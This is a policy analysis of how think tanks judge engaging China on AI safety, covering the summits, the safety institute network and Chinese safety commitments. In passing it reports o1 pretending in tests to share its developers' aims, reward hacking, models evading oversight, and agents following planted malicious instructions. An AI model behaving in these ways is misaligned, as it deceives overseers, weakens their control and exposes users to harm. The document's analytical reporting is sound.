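# How China-focused think tanks assess engaging China on AI safety

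## The meetings, the promises and the analysts

In 2023 the British government invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first global summit on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In late October, days before the summit, former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. According to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control, and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a meeting. Sunak kept to his decision, and said in a speech the week before the summit that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" the leading AI powers.

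Analysts at the research groups that follow China's AI policy have the same disagreement about whether the Chinese government means what it signs about AI safety, and whether Western governments gain by including China in talks. Concordia AI in Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Brookings Institution have all published on the subject.

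### The vocabulary

AI safety here means work to find, prevent and reduce harm from advanced AI systems. Most of the diplomacy concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its signatories were worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that act against their operators' intentions.

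The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that at the AI summits it clearly means safety. But *anquan* is also part of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and balancing it with development is one of Xi Jinping's core themes. CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community had taken shape. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may therefore mean keeping models under human control, but could as easily mean protecting them from hackers or protecting the state from threats. Translators have to choose one English word, which can make a promise look narrower than it was.

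### Four summits

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening session with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

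Wu's speech also included some complaints, two of which Bill Drexel, then an associate fellow at CNAS, identified in Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023). Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, modify them and run the result, and some people in the West had begun to fear that criminals or hostile states might misuse such models. Wu also asserted every nation's right to develop AI. Drexel took this as an allusion to US export controls on advanced AI chips and related technology, which Washington had tightened against China on 17 October. This was so close to the summit that Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), written two days before it began, suggested China might still pull out.

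On 2 November Sunak announced that "like-minded governments" and AI companies would work together on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official record of that session, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, but not China. When reporters asked why, Sunak said that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, and that Britain had achieved its aim of having China attend and sign the communiqué.

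Accounts differ on whether Wu took part in the second day. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Chinese representatives were not included in that day's talks. According to The Japan Times (2023), China's science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, although he was missing from the official handshakes and group photograph. Both accounts are probably partly right. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson write in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* that the organisers of the second summit reused the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. If China's Bletchley invitation was limited in the same way, Wu could have sat with the ministers while heads of government and company executives discussed testing elsewhere.

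The Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024 was divided in the same way. China was absent when leaders met by video on the first day, but Chinese officials, academics and company representatives attended the ministers' in-person meeting on the second. At the end, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that gives meaningful help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, or one that can evade human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China as a signatory or give a reason for its absence, though it says China "engaged" in the day's safety discussions. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments for developers, and MLex (2025) reported that two more, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the following February.

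In Paris, on 10–11 February 2025, the positions were reversed. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who was more senior than Wu, and signed the final statement. RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that the United States and Britain did not sign. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The statement was also broader than the earlier ones. It covered access to AI, energy use, jobs and open models, and included a few lines of praise for the safety work of Bletchley and Seoul.

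All three governments endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. The declaration was easy to endorse because the participants described its initiatives as voluntary and the word "safety" appears nowhere in it. The United States endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the same summit that the country would "totally reject global governance of AI".

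Accounts differ on how much of a presence China had at the New Delhi summit. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described China as "all but absent" and noted that the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. But Vice Minister Chen Jiachang spoke at the plenary session, according to a Chinese science ministry account republished by I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University. Officials from the foreign and science ministries also attended, and an I-AIIG scholar had served in one of the summit's working groups. The delegation was still thin for the world's second AI power.

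China, the United States and Britain each signed the main statement at three of these four summits, so the statements they left unsigned distinguish China from its critics better than the number they signed. The one China did not sign, in Seoul, was the most specific of the four about frontier risks, while the one the United States and Britain did not sign was mostly about other subjects.

The series continues in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). By then China may have its own forum in operation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

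### The network that China is not in

The summits are open to almost everyone, but the group of AI safety institutes is much smaller. An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that works on the safety of advanced AI, though Elmgren and Guest warn in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that bodies with this label vary a good deal. Several run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it might cause harm. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator that does almost no research and serves as an institute mainly by attending the meetings.

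Institutes and equivalent offices from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Elmgren and Guest write that the organisers did not invite China. DigiChina's writers say that some individual Chinese experts joined part of the proceedings and that the reasons for China's absence remain unclear.

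China's lack of a national safety institute at the time does not explain its exclusion, since Australia and Kenya had none either. Kenya had not even signed the network's founding document, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The network grew out of the testing session at Bletchley. The statement's signatories are the same ten countries and the European Union that took part in that session, and its opening paragraph cites the session's conclusions. China's exclusion therefore dates back to the second day of the first summit, a year before San Francisco and one day after China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

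The membership has not changed since, even though a coalition of Chinese institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), presented itself in February 2025 as the country's counterpart. When the network met in Seoul in 2026, under the new name of International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, its members were still the original ten, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AISI.

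### Who the analysts are

Concordia AI is unusual among these groups because it both reports on AI safety work in China and convenes forums on it. This gives it close access to the people it writes about, but also a stake in their work looking serious. That matters because much of the evidence that Chinese concern about frontier risk is real comes from its reports.

Matt Sheehan at Carnegie has proposed what he calls AI safety in parallel. Each country would reduce AI risks for its own reasons while exchanging information with the other, without waiting for a binding agreement. His colleague Scott Singer studies the Chinese experts and institutions working on AI safety. Both are more open to engagement than most of Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a commentary on British policy that describes the Bletchley invitation as "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

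Allen and Adamson at CSIS focus on the safety institutes. They credited the Seoul summit with two real achievements, one of which was the spread of these institutes "among advanced democratic countries", a measure of success that does not include China. After their piece on the summit, they published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which makes recommendations for the new group. Microsoft funded that paper and had an interest in how such testing would develop, since it had been one of the ten companies in the Bletchley testing session.

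Drexel was the most doubtful of the analysts who commented on Bletchley. He told Henshall that anyone who concluded from the summit that the two powers were coming together would "miss the forest for the trees", since Washington had declared something close to economic war on China over AI. He also said American diplomats often complain that they try to separate shared problems such as climate change or space debris from the rivalry, but China keeps linking them again. This is a second-hand account from one side of those negotiations, though it comes from people who attended them. CNAS's 2026 report on engaging China received money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropic funder that has long paid for AI safety research.

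Brookings authors have focused much of their attention on the direct talks that Washington and Beijing held in 2024 and again in 2026. Brookings also co-hosted a "Frontier AI Safety Science Dialogue" on the margins of the New Delhi summit. A researcher from I-AIIG attended the dialogue. Such meetings resemble what diplomats call Track II dialogue, in which scholars, former officials and others who hold no government post discuss matters that concern their governments. This one did not fit the term exactly, because the I-AIIG researcher had travelled to India with the official Chinese delegation.

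Carnegie, CNAS and Brookings all state that their publications represent only their authors' views. Carnegie and CNAS therefore have no institutional positions on China to compare, and colleagues at the same think tank can disagree.

### Sincerity and usefulness

Truss argued in her letter that Britain should exclude China from the talks because China would not keep its word. Sunak did not dispute that China would break its word. He argued that China is a leading AI power and that a serious conversation has to include it, which would hold whether or not Beijing was honest. The two were answering different questions, and the same problem recurs in much of the later argument among the analysts.

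Talking to China could be worthwhile even if it is insincere, as long as each side has its own reasons for wanting to reduce a particular danger. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave Henshall the example of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both backed despite poor relations because they shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading.

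Including China could be risky even if it is sincere. The governments in the Bletchley testing session planned to examine models for capabilities relevant to national security, and to share the results only where they could do so safely. A Chinese scientist who sincerely feared losing control of AI would still take home whatever they learned there about finding those capabilities. Drexel also raised the possibility that, if China's leaders came to believe export controls had put American AI out of reach, they might press for strict international safety rules and fully intend to see them enforced, in order to slow the United States down.

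## Whether China's safety commitments are sincere

Anyone testing Truss's charge that China would not keep its word would have to test at least four claims. Chinese officials might not believe that advanced AI is dangerous. They might believe it but mean something different by "safety" than Western readers do. They might mean the same thing but not intend to act on it. Or they might intend to act while companies and regulators carry on as before.

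Each possibility requires different evidence. The documents officials write for one another are the best evidence of what they believe, because it is easy to voice concern in a speech at a foreign summit. Definitions in Chinese rules and standards help show what the commitments mean. The best guide to the government's intentions is whether it accepts burdensome measures, such as a binding law or an agency with the power to stop a release. Conduct is the easiest to observe, through published test results and the behaviour of the models themselves, but it proves little about motive. A company may test its models thoroughly because its customers insist, and an official who truly fears losing control of AI may not act yet because they think the problem is ten years off.

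### What scientists and officials believe

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI collected safety papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only work on frontier models, defined as large general-purpose models and AI for scientific research. It left out military AI, the protection of model weights and data, and many safety papers on smaller models. It counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the last six months of that period, up from six a month over the previous seven. Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, was the most popular subject. Few papers dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

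Concordia published its latest edition in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Catherine Thorbecke's Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), puts the rise at roughly 60 per cent. Concordia also identified 28 key research groups, up from 11 in the 2024 edition, and 20 of the 28 are at universities.

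Both percentages compare single months, and one conference deadline can swell a month's output, so the 2024 averages were more reliable. The long-run growth is too large to be an accident of timing, but its exact size depends on the starting point. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* describes a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month in 2023". Concordia's own average for April to October 2023 was six a month, which makes the rise somewhat less than tenfold. The counts also don't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research has grown, since they give no total for the field.

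"Chinese" is also a loose label here, because one of the 11 groups in the 2024 edition belonged to Microsoft Research Asia. A paper is evidence of its writers' concerns, and these writers are mostly academics. In a ChinaTalk newsletter essay cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". The growth has happened inside universities and state-backed laboratories. Their leaders evidently tolerate the subject and may encourage it, but that does not show that the Party leadership shares the concern.

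Sheehan argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about AI safety was spreading upwards and that the issue had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang spoke of "red lines" that AI must not cross. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) records that another of the country's seven top officials warned the same forum a year later about unrestrained competition in AI. Both speeches were to an international audience, so a sceptic could reasonably see them as diplomacy.

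Texts written for domestic readers are harder to dismiss. In early 2026 state media mentioned "loss of control" after a study session of the top leadership, according to a later issue of the same newsletter. Then on 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). According to the article, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. Thibodeau cautions that the article does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it for the journal's own opinion.

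The article also has a political purpose. Qing praises the new World AI Cooperation Organization and blames export controls and exclusive "small circles" of countries for the lack of joint work on risk assessment. Alarm about AI strengthens the case for a global body in Shanghai. But a writer who only wanted to promote Chinese diplomacy could have made that case with deepfakes and hacked power grids, which Qing also describes, without telling Party members that AI might threaten human survival.

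Two months earlier, Chinese officials had seemed to take the opposite line. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development. A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Some Western observers concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on safety, but Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagree. Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one company's model on another's outputs. The official attacks were overwhelmingly about what he said about China and hardly addressed the idea of slowing down.

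The timing of the official reaction supports Sheehan and Zhuang's view. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had all said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered some of this, and the government made no statement. The same proposal drew official anger only when it came with demands for export controls, which suggests that officials objected to the controls. However, the government's earlier silence is only weak evidence that it sympathised with the proposal. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the wider Chinese technology press and policy community were mostly sceptical about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work. Their evidence of real interest comes from conversations with "some influential members" of that community, whom they do not name. People who talk to Carnegie researchers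 are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues.

### What the word covers

The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes the assumption that Beijing and Washington are worried about the same things. The project, which studies Chinese media and political language, was responding to a growing belief among Western researchers that the two sides were reaching a consensus. It argues that China's understanding of safe AI "diverges in fundamental ways" from the researchers' own. Daniel Remler's *Red Lines*, published by CNAS in June 2026, goes further and treats Chinese AI governance as a tool of political control.

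A good deal of evidence supports the view that "AI safety" in China often includes political control and information security. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese authorities have increasingly written political requirements into the technical standards for generative AI. Even Concordia's 2024 edition, which is sympathetic to Chinese safety work, acknowledged that the industry associations' safety projects dealt mainly with content and data security. One benchmark from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested models for both harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, used both "safety" and "security" rather than choosing one when he titled an issue of his newsletter *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

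*Anquan* is a broad term, but it can still include the narrow, technical meaning of safety. In March 2026 several Chinese agencies issued warnings about OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. According to Concordia's newsletter, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data, and that the agent could misread what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security warned in its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (the lobster stands for OpenClaw) that the agent might spread misinformation. Both agencies were talking about *anquan*, but the emergency team's concerns would be familiar to an American security engineer, while the ministry's concern is closer to what Remler describes.

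The *Qiushi* article contains the same mixture in a single paragraph, in which Qing moves from faked recordings of politicians and doctored historical footage to attacks on water systems, then to autonomous weapons and loss of control. Thorbecke, drawing on Concordia's 2026 edition, describes Chinese regulation as shifting from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as agents have spread. If she is right, the China Media Project and Remler accurately describe the older and more developed part of the system but leave out the part that is growing. Remler's argument holds for the rules with legal force, which have long required political obedience from models. But those rules don't show that Chinese officials care about nothing else. A government can fear both dissent and loss of control over AI, and a Party journal was warning about human survival five months after *Red Lines* appeared.

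### What Beijing intends to do

There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese government believes AI poses risks, but weaker evidence that it means to act on that belief. In a long report on AI safety published in November 2025, CAICT, a government think tank, accepted loss of control as a real risk of more general AI systems. Concordia's newsletter reported that CAICT ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. The ranking suggests that officials who took CAICT's advice would have had little reason to spend money or slow companies down over a danger they had sincerely acknowledged. It does not show bad faith, since many Western policymakers would have said much the same in 2025.

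The legal record fits that reading. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, legislators added a clause on AI that created no new requirements, and new guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, as Concordia noted. Yet Chinese regulators can move from draft to binding rule in well under a year when they regard a harm as urgent, as they did with AI companions. The cyberspace regulator published a draft regulation on them in December 2025 and issued the final version jointly with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. The final version softened several provisions but tightened the protection of children, according to Concordia's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

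Chinese authorities have mostly written guidance on loss of control. In 2026 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a 90-page report on AI agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework had already made preventing loss of control a principle, and a third version followed in September 2026. The same month, Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. These documents came after CAICT's ranking, so loss of control may have become a higher priority since. Voluntary standards matter in China because regulators often base later rules on them, but a framework does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

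CnAISDA, the coalition that presents itself as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, is another case where concern about AI risks exceeds the capacity to address them. Singer, Elmgren and Guest studied it for Carnegie in 2025 and judged that its leading experts seem truly worried about catastrophic risks. They also found that its main job is to represent China abroad and that its founders did not build it to test models, though some of its member institutions run their own tests. The choice still suggests that finding out whether Chinese companies' models were dangerous was not an urgent priority for the government, which would otherwise have given the new body the ability to test models before giving it a diplomatic role.

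### What companies do

Concordia's most awkward finding for Chinese industry is that only five of ten leading developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year, according to Thorbecke's account of the 2026 edition. The other five did not meet even this lenient standard, which a developer could meet by publishing one result with one model, whatever risk it tested for and however well.

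SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted releases instead of companies and found far less disclosure. It examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a published safety result to a particular model for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine releases had such results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. This method makes companies look worse than Concordia's does because it gives old and minor releases the same weight as flagships. Neither count covers tests that companies ran but did not publish.

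Alvin Wang Graylin, Paul Triolo and colleagues, who visited Chinese companies, give a reason for the silence in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written for the Asia Society. They describe laboratories that treat safety as compliance, under regulators who look mainly at content. Such a developer would test what the regulator checks before launch and would have little reason to publish anything about biological weapons or loss of control. The political emphasis that Remler criticises may explain some of the gap between what officials fear and what companies do.

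Remler also cites evidence that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from a 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose testers planted such instructions in material that an agent would come across while working for its user. This is a serious flaw that should matter to a business choosing an agent, but it doesn't show that China's government is insincere, because a government that fears AI can still preside over companies that secure their models badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Mistral came last, yet few people would conclude that the European Union, a leader in regulating AI safety, is insincere about it.

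### One promise, tested four ways

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. Among other things, they promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about what the models can do.

The document is much better evidence of what the signatories mean by safety than of what they believe about the risks. Singer found it close to the commitments that companies had made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier, so the signatories had at least put their names to something that Western developers would recognise as safety. It shows less about their beliefs because signing required little of them and staying out might have looked bad. Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability.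 Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", an ambition that many Western safety researchers would find alarming. The people running such companies could sincerely promise safety measures while having in mind a milder danger than the one *Qiushi* describes.

Chinese companies' safety commitments are voluntary. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* observes that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. DeepSeek may have had reasons unrelated to safety, but the commitments are not very binding if the country's best-known developer can decline to renew them.

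Concordia's five-of-ten figure indicates that disclosure is patchy among China's leading developers two years after much of the industry promised more openness. It does not show that half of the 17 signatories broke their word, because the two groups differ. At least seven signatories must fall outside Concordia's list of ten, and some of the ten may never have signed. A company could also keep a promise to test its models without publishing the results.

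Promises can be compared with conduct more closely at individual companies. DeepSeek signed in 2024 and received a failing grade in 2026, though Concordia has also written about DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, in which developers promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance was also patchy outside China. Z.ai has since released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which is a real precaution, but the company had promised to say in advance what would make it hold a model back.

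## Whether including China in summits and networks serves Western interests

"Including China" can mean at least four things: inviting Chinese officials to a meeting, admitting them to its closed sessions, asking them to sign a declaration, or making a Chinese institution a member of a technical network. One does not have to lead to another. China signed the Bletchley Declaration without joining the summit's testing session, and attended the Seoul summit without signing the ministers' statement.

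The drawbacks for the host depend on how China takes part. An invitation to a summit gives Beijing recognition but reveals little that the host would not tell reporters. A country that signs a joint statement usually expects a say in its wording. Closed sessions and network membership let Chinese officials see how Western governments test models for dangerous abilities, and where those governments disagree. A good reason for inviting China may therefore not justify sharing test methods with it.

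### The case for a seat

Supporters of including China argue that the dangers of frontier AI cross borders, that China builds frontier systems, and that rules made without China leave a gap.

Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, defended the first premise by citing o1, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had rated it a medium risk for helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in tests it had sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. Neither the British nor the Chinese government wants a terrorist to make a bioweapon using an AI model, whichever country it comes from. The premise is weaker for an AI failure confined to one country's power grid, because each government could prevent that alone, though both would want to prevent it.

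In 2023 the second premise was open to some doubt. Ding told Henshall that China was one of the two major players in frontier AI, but also that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese. Remler, who is dismissive of cooperation, provides some of the best recent evidence for the premise. *Red Lines* counts at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable capabilities", whose models anyone in the world can download. China still has far less computing power than the United States. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a UN scientific panel put China's share of the capacity in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 15 per cent, against 75 per cent for the United States.

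The third premise is the weakest. A seat closes the gap only if China then applies the rules, and Chinese bodies have adopted foreign rules without a seat. For example, 17 companies signed domestic commitments similar to Seoul's. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, conclude from such cases that countries readily adopt safety ideas that suit their own interests. They advise foreign governments to worry less about formal structures, which weakens the case for membership.

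Their study also contains the best evidence for inviting China. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, they argue that the presence of prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley and other international forums made AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. When Britain and the United States set up their institutes, a group of well-connected Chinese experts began to want one too. Bletchley was one of several influences. A Chinese science ministry document had called for human control of AI in 2021, and Chinese scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction six months before the summit. Anyone who helped build CnAISDA would also have a reason to play up the value of foreign contacts. But the invitation caused Britain little trouble beyond a domestic row, so even a modest effect would justify it.

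MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) express the clearest regret about China's absence from the network. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they write that the network began by "unfortunately excluding China", but they don't argue for admitting China now. They suggest that technical talks between Washington and Beijing might one day grow into a wider forum with no regulatory role. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary puts the steps in the same order. It argues that some precautions, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide, but that the two powers must first lay the foundation. On this view, Chinese membership of a network would follow progress between the two governments and could not replace it.

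### Standing, cohesion and the agenda

Critics of inclusion worry that it gives China standing it has not earned. Drexel suggested to Henshall that taking part in safety discussions might help Beijing whatever its leaders believed, if only by giving Chinese developers more time. Singer and his co-authors are much more sympathetic to engagement, but they too think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions.

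If Beijing wants standing, hosts can ask for something in return. The hosts at Bletchley got China to sign a text about catastrophic harm. A future host could ask for published safety tests, which half of China's leading developers have not provided. Some of the standing also goes to people Western governments have reason to help. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues count Yao among the experts who gained a stronger platform from CnAISDA.

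Drexel also complained that Beijing subordinates shared problems to its rivalry with Washington, though he called this "the perception on the American side, at least". Chinese diplomats could make much the same complaint about the export controls that Washington tightened just before Bletchley. If Drexel is right, Western governments should expect few concessions from China, but that is a poor reason not to invite it. Trager doubted that Washington could govern AI through export controls and agreements among its allies alone. He wanted summits to run alongside the G7 and bilateral talks, so that governments would have other channels if a summit disappointed.

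Another objection is that adding members weakens agreements. The summit texts offer some support, since the most specific of them, from Seoul, is the one China did not sign. But China signed the Bletchley text, so its presence does not rule out strong language. Keeping China out of a meeting would also not settle the West's own disagreement over global AI governance, which Washington has done much to cause. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande write in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* that the United States stood alone in opposing global AI governance at a Security Council debate in September 2025. Most Western states supported the new UN dialogue.

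The last main objection concerns the agenda. Remler argues that Beijing has long campaigned to make the United Nations the central venue for AI governance because it can build coalitions of developing countries there and exclude non-governmental organisations. Caroli and Mande largely agree, arguing that the Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a way to blunt American leadership and gain soft power. At the Security Council, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, attacked "high fences around a small yard", meaning export controls. Caroli and Mande also found that China's position was broadly the same as at Bletchley, which suggests that two years of invitations had done little to change it.

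But China sits in the United Nations whatever Western governments decide. If Beijing has the advantage there, Western governments should prefer to meet it at a summit where the host sets the agenda. CnAISDA was a small step in that direction because it showed that China would discuss frontier risks outside the UN. However, the document presented at its launch still made the UN the central platform. Caroli and Mande add that American refusal leaves a vacuum at the UN which China appears ready to fill. Remler proposes a monthly meeting of core American allies to share information about Chinese AI. Those allies could hold it and still invite a Chinese minister to a summit.

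Advocates and critics come closest to agreeing on technical secrets. Singer wanted Britain to check whether each technical exchange could improve China's AI. He favoured three projects from a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists: emergency preparations, safety guarantees for dangerous models, and research on how outsiders could verify a developer's tests. He judged these unlikely to give China new offensive capabilities or to reveal what Western models can do. His argument for inviting China to Bletchley therefore doesn't extend to the testing session, where governments planned to examine capabilities relevant to national security.

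### A capacity test, applied to China

Shortly before the network first met, Allen and Adamson at CSIS considered whether it should stay a closed group of high-capacity countries. They recommended opening it to more members, but suggested that applicants might first have to show they could contribute, for instance by having a minimum of expertise and capacity. They warned that without such a condition, the group could lose its nimbleness and its ability to agree as it grew, even if the newcomers shared its values. Countries that fell short could work with the network through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD.

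This passage of the paper does not mention China, but its test is still useful as an exercise because it deals with competence, not diplomacy.

China does well on expertise. DigiChina found that several of CnAISDA's member institutions already did work similar to that described in the network's mission statement, including evaluations and standards. Some of them test whether models will advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Singapore, a member of the network, has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on testing models with hostile prompts. Singer and his co-authors caution that the quality of the Chinese tests is sometimes unclear.

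In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the established institutes in the CSIS survey typically had 20 to 30 employees and about $10 million a year. But judging China by CnAISDA alone would be unfair, since France and Canada also divide the work of a safety institute among existing organisations. If its organisations were counted together, China would qualify more easily than some founding members, such as Kenya.

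Other parts of the paper make a Chinese application harder. Allen and Adamson wanted members' influence to match their contributions, and the network to extend American leadership. With its resources, China could claim a large say under the first rule and frustrate the second aim. They also noted that the law may limit what institutes can tell one another about models, and those limits would be tighter for China. The United States has put the Beijing Academy, a CnAISDA member, on its trade blacklist. China would probably pass the test as written, but the test was designed to keep out weak partners and offers no way to judge a strong one that the other members distrust.

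The network has since changed, so it would risk less by admitting China than the Bletchley testing group would have, and China would gain less by joining. It took a new name as it turned to the science of measurement, a focus members confirmed after talks in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 members completed their first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, which covers matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. AISI has published it, so Chinese institutions can read it without being members, though membership would let them help write the next one and hear the discussions behind it. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should not publish data sets on weapons and hacking, the most sensitive material, at all.

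### What exclusion leads to

Advocates of inclusion can also argue that China will build its own bodies if it is left out of Western ones. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) looks like the obvious example. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, eight months after the network's launch.

The history does not support this very well. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks before Bletchley, before anyone had excluded it from a testing session. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, described WAICO as a "natural development" of that initiative, and Xi Jinping said the organisation answered the call of the Global South. These are ceremonial remarks in a state news agency's report, but they fit what the organisation offers. China Economic Review's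 *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi used the launch to promise 5,000 AI training places over five years. Membership of a small network of model testers would not have given China a way to do that.

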